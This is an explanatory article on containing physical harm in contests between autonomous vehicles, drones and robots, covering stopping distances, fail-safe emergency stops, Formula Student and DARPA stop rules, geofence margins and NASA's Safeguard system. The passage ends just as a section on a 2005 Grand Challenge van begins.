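# Containing physical harm when competing AI agents control real equipment

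## What makes a contest between autonomous machines dangerous?

An autonomous machine is a vehicle, aircraft or robot that chooses its own movements while it runs. Since 2004, government agencies, universities and companies have held contests in which these machines race, share roads or play games against each other. Most of the car contests take place on closed courses, where teams can try manoeuvres that would be too risky on public roads, as Gan and Labi (2026) argue in *High-Speed Driverless Racing*.

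A closed course keeps most of the public away, but drivers, officials and spectators may still be near machines that can be heavy and fast and often run experimental software. A contest also adds rivals whose next moves are uncertain, and it usually rewards whoever finishes fastest.

An AI agent is software that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. The term covers both a racing car's route planner and a language model (a program trained on text, like those behind chatbots) that sends commands to a drone.

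### The contests

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the first large contests. Its Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005 sent driverless vehicles across the desert. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 was held on the streets of a former air base in California, where vehicles had to obey traffic law among human-driven cars. According to DARPA, 11 of the 89 teams that applied reached the final.

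Roborace, an electric racing series, began in 2016 and lost its owner's backing in 2022. Teams wrote their own software for identical cars. *A Review of Full-Sized Autonomous Racing Vehicle Sensor Architecture* (Mar, Chellapandi and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a test car, DevBot, which had a seat for a human driver. It also describes a faster car, Robocar, which had no cockpit, so nobody on board could take over.

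Formula Student is an engineering competition in which university students design and build single-seat racing cars. It has had a driverless class since 2017. The cars must find their way round a narrow track marked with blue and yellow cones, and the rules forbid remote control during a run, as *The Software Stack That Won the Formula Student Driverless Competition* (2022) explains. Formula Student Germany's *Event Handbook 2026* (2026) still lists a Driverless Cup.

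In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, university software drives identical full-size racing cars. *HALO* (2025) gives their speeds as more than 150 mph (240 km/h). Thirty teams entered and nine got past the simulation stage, according to *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023). Each car ran alone against the clock at Indianapolis in October 2021, before cars raced in pairs and tried to overtake each other at Las Vegas in January 2022. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League also uses full-size single-seaters. In September 2026 it raced at Imola in Italy on the same programme as conventional motor races, as Al Zaabi (2026) reported in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*.

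Smaller machines compete too. Multi-rotor drones race through a series of gates, and two-legged robots run, play football or fight in humanoid games.

The danger depends a good deal on whether rivals share the course. A car racing alone has to know where the track goes. Once a rival is beside it, the car must also predict what the rival will do, while the rival's software is trying to predict the first car's moves. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) surveyed racing research up to the end of 2021 and found that it relied heavily on cars racing alone.

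### From sensor to motion

A chain of software and hardware connects the outside world to an autonomous vehicle's wheels. Betz and colleagues divide it into perception, planning and control. Talos, the Land Rover that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) entered in the Urban Challenge, is a well-documented example. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) describe it in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*.

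Talos carried cameras, 15 radars and several lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Perception software used their readings to estimate the car's position and detect obstacles and lanes. A module called the navigator broke the mission into short-term goals between 1 and 60 metres ahead. The motion planner then searched for a path to the next goal and checked it against a map of where the car could drive. Finally, a controller converted the path into commands for the steering drive, throttle and brakes. These are the car's actuators, the parts that turn commands into motion or force.

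Every step in controlling a machine takes time. Mar and colleagues report that one team's planner for the DevBot 2.0 produced an average of 16.8 new plans a second in tests at up to 212 km/h. At 212 km/h, the car travels about 3.5 metres between plans.

An early software error can also carry through to the steering. In October 2020, a DevBot 2.0 autonomous car left the grid at Thruxton, a British circuit, and steered straight into a concrete barrier. Car Throttle's *Roborace Autonomous Car Crashes Into Wall Immediately After Setting Off* relays an explanation one of the engineers posted on Reddit. During the initialisation lap, the steering signal had become "not a number", a computer's marker for an undefined result. A later stage converted the marker into a very large number, and the steering turned hard right. Nothing between the software and the steering rejected the command, although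 a human driver would be unlikely to make that turn.

Teams build the decision-making part of the chain in several ways. One is a hand-written planner, in which people set the rules and formulas, such as the speed planner for the DevBot 2.0 in *Real-Time Adaptive Velocity Optimization for Autonomous Electric Cars* (2020). It looks for the speeds that minimize travel time along a path within limits on motor power, braking and tyre grip. When it would otherwise find no solution, it can exceed the grip limit by up to 3%, at a heavy penalty in the calculation. It also keeps an emergency plan that stops the car as soon as possible on the same path. An engineer can find each of these limits in the code and change it.

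A trained policy is a function, usually a neural network, that has learned from examples or from trial and error which action to take in which situation. Betz and colleagues treat such "end-to-end" driving as a separate class because it goes directly from perception to the actuators. The network may contain no explicit minimum distance to the next car, so designers have to infer the policy's behavior from tests or enforce the distance with other software. Many machines combine trained and conventional methods. Formula Student teams, for example, use trained networks to detect the cones and often plan the route by conventional means.

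A language model works from a text description of the task, often with camera images. It either writes a program for the machine or issues commands one at a time, such as "fly forward two metres". Ordinary control software then carries out the command, because a model generally takes much longer to reply than a motor controller takes to complete one cycle. The model can issue any command the interface permits, which makes it harder to list in advance what the machine might do.

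### Speed, mass and stopping distance

How much harm a moving machine can do depends first on its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it moves:

E = ½mv²

The DevBot 2.0, the Roborace car, has a mass of 1,160 kg. Herrmann, Passigato and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Minimum Race-Time Planning-Strategy for an Autonomous Electric Racecar* that it could physically reach about 220 km/h, or 61 m/s, on the Monteblanco circuit in Spain. At that speed its kinetic energy is about 2.2 million joules, as much as it would gain by falling 190 metres. The speed is realistic, since a professional driver reached 61.5 m/s there in March 2019 and software from a Technical University of Munich team reached 58 m/s, as Hermansdorfer, Betz and Lienkamp (2020) report in *Benchmarking of a software stack for autonomous racing*.

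A 15 kg robot dog walking at 1 m/s has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a one-kilogram bag dropped from a table. The car has nearly 300,000 times as much. Its greater mass accounts for a factor of only 77, and the rest comes from its speed, because kinetic energy increases with the square of speed.

Kinetic energy is a poor guide to some injuries. A robot's motors can keep pressing after the first contact, so 7.5 joules describes a bump from the dog but does little to predict the injury to a finger caught in its leg joint. Drone propellers can cut even when the aircraft is hovering. Batteries are a separate hazard, including for team members who handle a car after a crash. The 2021 Formula Student car from the Karlsruhe team KA-RaceIng weighs only 214 kg, but its 470-volt battery holds 5.2 kilowatt-hours, or nearly 19 million joules.

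Whether a machine hits anything at all depends on the distance it needs to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The stopping distance d is in metres, v is the speed when the danger appears, t is the delay in seconds before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration from braking, in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance covered during the delay. The second is the braking distance. The brakes must remove the vehicle's kinetic energy, so the braking force ma multiplied by the braking distance must equal ½mv². The mass cancels out, so a heavy vehicle that decelerates at the same rate as a light one stops in the same distance.

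A car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², covers 6.7 metres before the brakes act and 15 metres while they work, so it needs about 22 metres to stop. Talos detected obstacles reliably out to about 30 metres, so a car with that range could have stopped for a stationary object. Two such cars approaching each other head-on need about 43 metres between them to stop. At 220 km/h, with the same delay and braking, a single car needs about 340 metres.

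Racing tyres offer more grip, but the software determines how much of it to use. In the same car at Monteblanco, deceleration peaked at 17.4 m/s² with the human driver and 9.2 m/s² with the Munich software. The delay also matters. An emergency stop overrides the controller and brings the machine to a safe state. When a person triggers it, the delay includes the time that person takes to notice the problem and react, as well as computing time.

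### Who can be hurt, and what counts as harm

A driverless race still involves many people. Thousands watched DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007. DARPA staff were spread around the course as safety officials, and 30 professional drivers created traffic in ordinary cars fitted with safety cages, racing seats and fire systems. Another driver followed each robot in a chase vehicle, and team members came close to the robots when recovering and repositioning them between missions. In a DevBot, a safety driver could sit in the car, ready to take over.

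Injuries, damage and near misses need to be counted separately. An injury is bodily harm to a person. Damage is harm to a machine or other property. A near miss is an event that almost caused injury or damage but, through intervention or luck, caused neither. When Roborace ran two DevBots together in Buenos Aires in 2017, one crashed and the other avoided a dog that had run onto the track, according to Scientific American's *Robots Start Your Engines*. A repair bill would include the crash but not the near miss with the dog.

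How dangerous an event looks depends on whether near misses are counted. Fletcher and colleagues reviewed the webcast and vehicle logs of the Urban Challenge final and listed two low-speed collisions and five near misses between robots in about six hours. The collision between the MIT and Cornell cars left only minor scrapes. The list uses no fixed threshold for a near miss and could omit events that neither source captured, so five is better read as a minimum than as a rate. During the eight days of qualifying, a robot also struck one of the traffic cars, which deserves more weight than the scrapes because there was a person inside.

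### What the wish to win adds

In a race, a safeguard that slows a vehicle can lower its finishing position. *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), by a team that entered the Indy Autonomous Challenge, describes the task as staying safe and minimising time while other vehicles try to do the same.

At Monteblanco, the Munich team's software needed 69.98 seconds for a lap, against 63.03 for the professional driver. Hermansdorfer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to cautious acceleration limits, and add that safety distances "limit the vehicle's ability to compete". When a car's position estimate is less precise, it also loses time because it must keep larger margins. For future work, the team proposed letting the software adjust its safety distances while driving. That need not be reckless, since better information can justify a smaller margin, but the aim was to reduce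 lap time.

A planner that minimises time also tends to use up whatever margin its designers allow. *Real-Time Adaptive Velocity Optimization* notes that the fastest solution to the optimisation problem usually lies at many of its limits. In Herrmann and colleagues' calculation for a two-lap race, the car's battery had to begin reducing its power at 50 °C for safety. When the battery started at 48 °C, the computed strategy eased off just enough to reach 50 °C exactly at the finish line. Staying within the limit made the race take 149.59 seconds, compared with 142.12 from a cold start. The plan still left no room for an error in the temperature model. With a planner of this kind, safety depends heavily on where people set the limits and how well they know the machine.

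Wanting to win also gives teams a reason to be careful, because a wrecked car does not finish. But they have less reason to protect a rival's car or an official beside the track than their own car, unless endangering others hurts their chances of winning, as it did under DARPA's 2007 rules, when officials gave time penalties for dangerous driving.

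## How does an emergency stop work, and when has one failed?

People press an emergency stop when something on the machine has already gone wrong, so it has to work despite other faults. A button that sends a "stop" signal works only if the button, the wiring, the radio and the power supply all work, and a fault in any of them can stay hidden until someone presses the button. Engineers therefore usually design the machine to need a continuous signal to keep moving and to stop when the signal disappears. With this fail-safe design, a cut wire, a lost radio link or a dead battery has the same effect as pressing the button.

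### A signal that has to keep coming

The small research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) has a simple emergency stop. An experimenter holds a trigger wired to the vehicle for as long as it drives. Releasing the trigger opens a relay (an electrically operated switch), which cuts power to the drive motor without involving any software. The motor also has a brake that engages whenever it loses power.

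When a computer program crashes, its output can stay stuck at the last value, so a steady voltage meaning "all is well" might continue long after the crash. Designers instead use a heartbeat signal, a regular message whose absence counts as a fault. In the student racing car of *Autonomous Formula Racecar* (2020), the main computer switches a voltage between 0 and 5 volts every 10 milliseconds (a 50 Hz square wave). If the switching stops, a separate backup controller takes over the emergency brake. The model-sized car in *NeoRacer* (2026) has a timer that halts it when commands from the main computer stop arriving. If the car loses the radio link to its handheld transmitter, its throttle goes to neutral.

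A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. The DevBot that hit the wall at Thruxton was still receiving steering commands, so a check for missing messages would probably not have detected a fault.

Designers also have to decide how long a machine can go without a valid message before it triggers a stop. If the limit is short, a few missing messages cause a false stop, which can end the run in a race. A longer limit lets the machine travel further before it reacts. On the XAV-250, a pickup truck that a team from Ford, Delphi and Honeywell entered in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, the throttle received a command every 10 milliseconds and dropped to zero after 83 milliseconds without a valid one. At 30 mph, the truck would cover about 1.1 metres in that time.

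Some emergency stops trigger only when they receive a stop message, not when they lose the signal. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a radio receiver of this kind for robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground spaces. The receiver's output is low during normal operation and goes high only when a stop message arrives, so a robot out of radio range keeps running, and the stop cannot help if the radio link fails. This design is practical underground, where robots often lose contact and would otherwise keep halting. DARPA wanted the stop mainly so that its staff could safely enter the course and collect robots after a run. It also required a separate stop operated by the team, and buttons on the robots.

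### Stop categories

Factory machinery has a standard vocabulary for what happens after the signal. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the actuators immediately. The machine coasts, or mechanical brakes stop it.
- **Category 1** keeps the actuators powered while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes the power.
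- **Category 2** also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. The stop must be available at all times and must override every other function, without disabling other protections such as a means of freeing a trapped person. After someone presses the button, the stop command must stay in force until it is reset by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The standard treats an emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protective measures, since it usually depends on somebody noticing the danger.

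A Category 2 stop is convenient for a machine that will soon move again, but the machine stays still only while its powered controls keep working.

### DARPA's pause and disable

The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, for its first desert race in 2004, describes two kinds of emergency stop, "normal" and "disable". In normal mode, the vehicle's own computers bring it to a prompt stop, all systems stay on, and the vehicle can resume when the stop signal ends. Disable mode is for a vehicle that has been disqualified or whose normal stop has failed. It shuts down the engine or motor and any other systems necessary to make sure the vehicle stops.

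In the preferred design, officials could switch the normal stop on and off, but the disable command latched so that nobody could undo it by radio. Each vehicle also needed a button on the outside that a person could press while the vehicle moved at walking pace. A siren and a flashing light had to run for at least five seconds before the vehicle moved and turn off after an emergency stop, so people nearby could tell whether a vehicle had been stopped or had only paused to compute a path.

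By the time of the Urban Challenge, the emergency stop's three states were run, pause and disable. A paused robot could continue its mission. Disable killed the engine, and the team had to recover the vehicle. Pause resembles a category 2 stop, which would not qualify on its own as an emergency stop under ISO 13850. Disable is closer to category 0.

The rules let teams design the wiring inside their vehicles. Overbot, a Grand Challenge entry, used a chain of relays. Its stop opened the ignition circuit and drove the brake actuator until a pressure switch showed the brakes were on. It also cut the current to an electromagnet in the throttle, which dropped the throttle to idle. The throttle and ignition therefore failed safe, but the actuator needed power to apply the brakes.

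### Formula Student's driverless stop, step by step

Formula Student (2026) prescribes much more of the mechanism in its rules for the 2026 season.

A **shutdown circuit** is a loop of switches connected in series, so opening any one of them breaks the loop. In an electric car, the loop powers the relays that connect the high-voltage battery to the rest of the drive system. In a petrol car, it controls the power to the ignition, fuel injectors and fuel pumps. Breaking the loop removes the drive power, whatever the software commands.

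The failure of a critical electronic signal must also trigger a safe state. The rules list broken wires, short circuits, impossible sensor readings, corrupted data and late messages as failures. Teams set the allowed delay for messages according to the danger, up to 500 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in that time.

**Remote emergency system.** A person beside the track holds a radio transmitter with a stop button and a "Go" control. The receiver in the car has a relay in the shutdown circuit. According to Formula Student's *Driverless Specification 2026* (2026), the relay opens when someone presses stop, the radio signal disappears, or the receiver loses power. If the signal disappears, the receiver warns the car's computer 200 milliseconds before the shutdown.

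All teams must use the same model of transmitter and receiver, which is certified to safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels for safety electronics. For each run, officials can also issue an electronic key that switches the radio to different frequencies from those used in training.

Removing the drive power leaves a moving car rolling, so the car also needs a **stored-energy brake** that works without electricity. Its energy must be stored mechanically, and a loss of electrical power must apply it at once. *Winning Through Simplicity* (Friedrich, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the University of Bayreuth's car for the 2020/2021 season. In an emergency, compressed air flows from tanks into cylinders, which press on the pistons that pressurise the brake fluid. The front and rear brakes have independent air and fluid circuits. A valve passes on the higher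 of the pressures from the emergency system and the pedal, so a driver can always brake harder.

Under the 2026 rules, the emergency brake's electrical supply must run through a relay that the shutdown circuit powers. Opening that circuit therefore cuts the drive and releases the brake's stored energy at the same time. The steering may keep working during the stop.

An empty air tank may go unnoticed until someone needs the brake. In the Bayreuth car, the electric motors did all the normal braking in autonomous mode, so ordinary driving did not test the hydraulic brakes. The rules require each car to check that its brake system works and builds up pressure as expected before it reports that it is ready. Monitoring continues during the run, and the car must stop itself if one more fault could leave it unable to brake.

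Friedrich and colleagues tested their check on a simulation of the air circuit, with faults such as leaks, blocked pipes, stuck valves and sensors giving a constant wrong reading. The check found every modelled failure of a single component and most combinations of up to three. There were too many combinations to test them all. The tests also showed that one pressure sensor was not enough to guarantee an empty tank before a person drove the car, so the team concluded that at least two were needed. These results cover only the faults the team thought to model.

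**Status lights.** Three lights, one on each side and one at the rear, show people around the car what state it is in:

| Status | Light | Condition of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Autonomous system not ready to drive |
| Ready | Steady yellow | Checks passed, brakes on |
| Driving | Flashing yellow | Moving, or about to move |
| Emergency | Flashing blue | Emergency brake activated |
| Finished | Steady blue | Mission complete, car stationary |

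The car must stay in "Ready" for at least five seconds before it accepts the "Go" signal, and in "Driving" for at least three seconds before it moves. In "Emergency", it also sounds an intermittent alarm for eight to ten seconds. Nobody may sit in the car while the master switch for the autonomous system is on, and the team must lock that switch off whenever the car leaves the driving area.

The car must start slowing within 200 milliseconds of the shutdown circuit opening. Its average deceleration must exceed 10 m/s² on a dry track, and the car must remain stable. After a single failure, the brake "should" still achieve at least half the required performance, a softer wording than for the other limits.

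*Design and Development of a Pedal-Box-Integrated Emergency Brake System* (Hreiz, 2026) reproduces the 2025 rules, which set a practical test. The car accelerated to at least 40 km/h, an official triggered the remote stop, and the car had to halt within 8.5 metres. By the stopping-distance formula, a car at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) covers 2.2 metres during a 200-millisecond delay and 6.2 metres while braking at 10 m/s², a total of 8.4 metres, which is only 0.1 metres inside the limit. With the same delay, a car that reached 45 km/h before the trigger would need to brake at about 13 m/s² to pass.

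Too much braking force can lock a car's tyres, as the oversized emergency brake did on the 2025 car of Hreiz's team at the Polytechnic University of Turin. A locked tyre generally grips less than one that is still turning, and it cannot steer the car.

Many teams have struggled to meet the safety rules. At Formula Student Germany in 2019, only a quarter of the qualified driverless teams competed in even one driving event. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this mainly to hardware failures and inadequate safety concepts. Inspection probably kept some dangerous cars off the track, but the figure does not distinguish them from cars that broke down.

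### The truck that ignored a pause

*A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team's own truck, the XAV-250, failed. The failure shows what can happen when an emergency stop relies on the same parts as normal driving.

The truck braked through a modified production anti-lock brake module. Carmakers design these modules for short bursts of use, and this one could hold the truck still for only about ten minutes. A timer in its software cut off the truck's main brakes before heat could damage the module. But the engine was still running, so without brakes the truck would roll forward at idle speed.

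The team had seen a similar time-out when DARPA officials visited to assess the truck before the qualifying event. DARPA suggested shifting the transmission into park and releasing the brakes during a long pause to let the module cool. The team had already thought of this but had not had time to do it, and they made the change after the visit.

It did not prevent a second failure at the 2007 qualifying event. The truck waited seven hours in the sun, on one of the hottest days, before its last run. An overloaded computer network then made it stutter, and DARPA sent it back to start again. On the second attempt it reached a stop sign, where its software apparently mistook a change in the road surface for a curb and kept it stopped. After a short wait, the truck rolled across the street and onto a lawn.

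DARPA sent a pause command, which had no effect. It then sent a disable command, and the truck stopped. The logs showed that the brake module had reported overheating and would not apply pressure.

A pause command went to the computer that coordinated the truck's throttle and brakes, and that computer signaled the brake module to apply pressure, as it did in normal driving. The disable function used a relay circuit, independent of all the computers, to apply the parking brake with a separate actuator.

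McBride and colleagues do not explain why the earlier fix didn't help. The fix shifted the truck into park only after an extended stop, so the stop at the sign may have been too short to trigger it. Hours in the sun may also have left the module unable to absorb much more heat.

### Why a stop needs its own parts

An emergency stop that shares a component with the controller fails when that component fails. Suppose the normal brakes and the emergency stop each fail on one run in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one run in 10,000. But if both systems depend on a module that fails on one run in 1,000, the chance of losing both is at least one in 1,000, ten times higher, however reliable the other parts are.

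Other contest designs avoid some of this sharing. The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC) requires both the emergency stop button on the vehicle and the wireless emergency stop to be "hardware based and not controlled through software". The *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* of Austin Robot Technology, another 2007 team, describes a purely mechanical stop.

Two separate radio receivers for an emergency stop give less protection than they appear to if the same interference can disrupt both. The XAV-250 had a second remote stop as a backup. During DARPA's visit, the backup stopped working when people transmitted on more than one 2.4 GHz handheld radio at once, and the team did not use it at the qualifying event.

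Software is still useful for stopping a machine. The XAV-250's pause was designed to slow it gradually while it continued to steer, which is often safer than shutting everything down. DARPA's arrangement allowed for that and kept a cruder stop, disable, as a backup, which worked at the qualifying event. But someone had to notice that pause had failed before sending disable. The truck was only rolling at idle speed. At 30 mph, it would have travelled another 27 metres for every two seconds of delay. A later section discusses who should make that decision and whether they can make it in time.

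### When cutting the power makes things worse

A stationary car with its brakes on is usually safe, apart from the danger of another car hitting it, and it needs no power to stay stopped. But cutting the power to a machine that needs it to stay upright or in the air can cause an accident.

In DARPA's Triage Challenge, ground robots and drones look for casualties and assess their injuries. The rules (DARPA, 2026) require each team to have its own wireless stop, every ground robot to have a remote stop that DARPA operates, and each robot or drone heavier than 10 kg to have a physical stop button. DARPA's remote stop must halt a ground robot's movement without cutting its power, so that robots that need power to stand do not fall over. DARPA listed this instruction among its rule changes in June.

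The time limits are much looser than Formula Student's. A ground robot must stop moving within 30 seconds of a command from the team's own wireless stop, and a machine must stop moving within five seconds of someone pressing the physical button. The robots may travel at up to 5 m/s, so the 30-second limit would do little to protect someone directly in a robot's path.

For drones, the team's stop normally means hovering or flying back to the launch point. If the stop instead cut the power to a 9 kg drone at 30 metres, the contest's weight and height limits, the drone would hit the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. That is well above the contest's speed limit of 15 m/s. The drone would have about 2,600 joules of kinetic energy on impact, compared with 1,000 at the speed limit.

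The right response also depends on where the drone is. Returning to the launch point can be sensible outdoors, but inside a building it could send the drone into a wall. DARPA therefore tells teams to make small indoor drones land where they are if they lose their radio link.

A drone can respond to a lost signal by hovering, flying home or landing, but each of these needs working motors and much of the normal flight control system. If that system has failed, the choice may be between uncontrolled flight and a deliberate fall, so flight termination is closely tied to the boundaries that keep people out from underneath.

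## How are machines kept inside a boundary?

A geofence is a boundary defined by coordinates. A machine must not cross it, or must obey a limit while inside it. Because a geofence exists only in software, it works only while a computer can track the machine's position.

### How a geofence works

The organisers define the permitted area as a polygon by listing its corners, usually as latitudes and longitudes. The machine estimates its position, typically by combining satellite navigation (GPS) with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Software then checks whether that position is inside the polygon.

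In a common test, the computer draws an imaginary line from the machine to a distant point and counts how many edges of the boundary polygon the line crosses. The machine is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even, however irregular the shape. The computer repeats the test several times a second.

A moving machine cannot stop instantly, so the software also calculates the distance to the nearest edge and acts before the machine gets there. The software may warn an operator, slow the machine down, turn it round or stop it. Some drone systems cut the motors.

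### How much margin a boundary needs

Suppose a drone flies straight towards the true limit at speed v and starts to react when its estimated distance from the limit is m. If the position estimate can be wrong by up to e, the real distance may be only m − e. The drone needs its full stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), within that space, where t is the delay and a is the braking deceleration. The margin must therefore be at least:

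m = e + vt + v²/(2a)

A drone flying at 20 m/s with a position error of up to 3 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² needs a margin of 3 + 10 + 40 = 53 metres to stop inside the boundary. At 10 m/s, it needs 18 metres.

A margin like this takes up a lot of space. On a field 200 metres square, a 53-metre margin on every side leaves a usable square 94 metres wide, or 22% of the area. An 18-metre margin leaves 67%. The software can save space by recalculating the margin from the drone's current speed, which lets a slow drone fly closer to the edge. A team can also shrink the calculated margin by assuming a smaller error or harder braking, but this doesn't change the drone's actual error or braking.

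If the system cuts the motors instead, the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height h, it takes √(2h/g) seconds to reach the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². From 30 metres that is about 2.5 seconds, so a drone flying at 20 m/s would land nearly 50 metres further on, ignoring air resistance and wind. This is about as much room as braking needs in the example above.

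### Speed limits that depend on position

Some geofences limit a machine's speed instead of keeping it out. Under the Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Final Competition Rule Set*, cars may drive at up to 60 mph in the pit lane but only 30 mph in a "slow zone" beside the pit boxes in use. The rules give the latitude and longitude of the zone's two ends, which are about 390 metres apart. The zone includes an approach buffer, so the lower limit starts before a car reaches the first box in use.

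With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 58 metres to slow from 60 to 30 mph. If its position estimate lags 10 metres behind its true position, it will brake 10 metres late and enter the zone at about 39 mph. The buffer gives it room to finish slowing down.

The organisers also had to decide when a team should get another attempt after a bad position estimate. A team is more likely to get one if a GPS receiver fails or the network stops delivering GPS corrections, but less accurate measurements alone are not enough. A car that stops because its position has become uncertain may therefore lose its run, which gives teams a reason to tolerate some uncertainty and keep driving.

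### Boundaries and lost links in student drone contests

In the Student Unmanned Aerial Systems competition (SUAS), aircraft from university and school teams fly a route, map an area and drop a payload. Sixty-four teams qualified to fly in September 2026, when the event moved to Tulsa, Oklahoma, according to RoboNation's *International Students Put Autonomous Aerial Systems to the Test at Skyway Range* (2026).

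The 2025 edition of RoboNation's *Rules* required aircraft to stay inside the mission boundary, and crossing it ended the flight. The safety inspection in RoboNation's *Appendix B* required an aircraft to return automatically to coordinates specified by the organisers after 30 seconds without communications with the ground. After three minutes, it had to terminate its flight at the same coordinates.

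Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight, even if that destroys the aircraft. A multi-rotor drone closes its throttle and falls. A fixed-wing aircraft could glide a long way with its throttle closed, so it must also raise its elevator fully, turn its rudder fully right, and set its ailerons and flaps to their limits. These settings should make it stall and spiral down steeply.

The timers alone do not keep an aircraft inside the boundary. At 20 m/s, it can fly 600 metres in the first 30 seconds, and during that time the autopilot must follow the planned route without help. Returning home also requires a good position estimate. An aircraft that has lost both its radio link and its position may be unable to follow the route or return home.

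SUAS teams also had to show the boundary and the aircraft's position on a map at the ground station. Their safety functions had to run on on-site equipment that the team controlled, without relying on the public internet or a cloud provider, so a language model in a remote data centre could not be responsible for bringing the aircraft home.

Other contests rely more on teams and referees. At a contest at the Mojave Air & Space Port in California, each team had to supply its own plan for a lost link or loss of control, according to Cal State LA (2026). RECF's *ADC Pro 2026-2027 Off Grid Manual*, which covers a contest for school teams, allows a referee to order a team to land and disable a drone that gets too close to the audience.

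### NASA's independent geofence

Stevens and Atkins point out in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* that most drone geofences run inside the autopilot, on the same hardware and software that fly the aircraft. A fault that sends the drone off course can disable its geofence too. NASA's Safeguard is a separate box with its own sensors. Dill, Young and Hayhurst write in *SAFEGUARD* that it can enforce speed and altitude limits as well as boundaries.

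*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes how NASA prepared Safeguard for a planned drone contest. Small companies' drones were to search a field 50 metres square, where mannequins would represent the casualties of a simulated natural disaster.

Safeguard receives position data from two GPS sources. It orders a termination if either source fails, if the two disagree too much, or if the drone flies too high or gets too close to the boundary for its speed and height. To check the distance to the boundary, it calculates where the drone would land if the motors stopped at that moment, and adds allowances for navigation error and wind.

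The order goes to an interface box, which fires a small explosive cutter that severs the power cable to the motors. The autopilot stays powered and keeps recording. Unlike Formula Student's stored-energy brake, the cutter needs a working electrical supply to fire.

NASA introduced the cutter in stages. In six test flights, a light came on in place of the cutter. In two more, the cutter severed a spare wire. The team connected the cutter to the motors only after these flights.

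Safeguard's first real termination followed an unplanned fault, which was a more realistic test than the fault NASA had prepared. The drone, a Tarot X6, was supposed to complete a search and then fly towards the southwest boundary. Instead, it surged upwards when its operator switched to automatic flight, then began an emergency descent without holding its position. The wind carried it west. Safeguard cut the motors while the safety pilot was trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the boundary.

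The second drone, a DJI S1000, flew towards the boundary as planned. It was travelling at 4.9 m/s at a height of about 30 metres when Safeguard cut the motors. It fell for three seconds and landed 15 metres further on, in a net the team had laid where it expected the drone to fall. The team had lost part of the flight data in the first crash, but the net saved the data from this flight.

The first drone travelled 6.1 metres further, and the second 3.1 metres further, than predicted by a simple calculation that ignored air and wind. From this, the team estimated that a drone falling from 30 metres drifts 0.57 metres for each knot of wind. It would therefore drift 8.6 metres in a 15-knot wind, the strongest the contest would allow. At the contest's recommended maximum speed of 5 m/s and height of 30 metres, the drone's own speed would carry it another 12.4 metres, for a total of 21.

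The team rounded the wind allowance up to 10 metres. A simulation that varied wind and air resistance gave a worst case of 22.5 metres, which is consistent with that allowance. But the simulation also relied on data from the same two falls, which took place in winds of 6 and 8 knots, so the figure for 15 knots is an extrapolation.

At the first proposed site, the search field came within 27 metres of the boundary. A drone at the edge of the field would have had less than 5 metres to spare for position error and everything else. At the second site, a racetrack, the gap was about 40 metres.

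The proposed scoring gave squares near the edge of the search field up to 100 points, to encourage competitors to fly as close to the edge as possible. Other scoring rules favoured safety. Corner squares carried no points, and drones would earn half points above 30 metres and none above 35, which discouraged teams from flying higher, where a falling drone would travel further.

### Nets, cages and races without GPS

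A drone without GPS cannot check its position against a boundary defined by latitude and longitude. In the 2026 AI Grand Prix, founded by the defence company Anduril, every team flew an identical drone with one camera and neither GPS nor lidar, and the teams did not know exactly where the gates would be. Software can estimate a drone's movement from camera images, but small errors build up, and the estimate can fail completely when the image blurs. The boundary for such a race therefore must not depend on the drone's own position estimate.

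Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes the semi-final in California. Each team had four drones and was out if it wrecked them all. A team from Kazakhstan flew its drone at full speed and crashed it into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys flew cautiously, finding one gate at a time, and came ninth out of fifteen, which qualified it for the final in Ohio.

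A net can contain a drone whatever its software does. The average force in a collision equals the drone's kinetic energy divided by the distance over which it stops. A 1 kg drone at 20 m/s has 200 joules of kinetic energy. If a net gives by half a metre, the average force is 400 newtons, about the weight of a 40 kg load. If the same drone hits a rigid wall and crumples by 2 centimetres, the average force is 10,000 newtons and the drone is much more likely to break apart.

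People need to stand further from the net than it can stretch, and the mesh must be fine enough to stop propeller fragments as well as whole drones. A drone can fly over a net that has no roof, which is one reason to use a full cage.

An enclosure has to withstand the fastest drone that might hit it. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that an autonomous drone finished ahead of three former human world champions. Doubling a drone's speed quadruples its kinetic energy, so a net that stops a slow drone may not stop one flying fast enough to win a race.

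### The van that lost track of its position

The margin formula assumes that the designers know the largest possible position error. In DARPA's 2005 Grand Challenge, the error grew well beyond what the software recognised.

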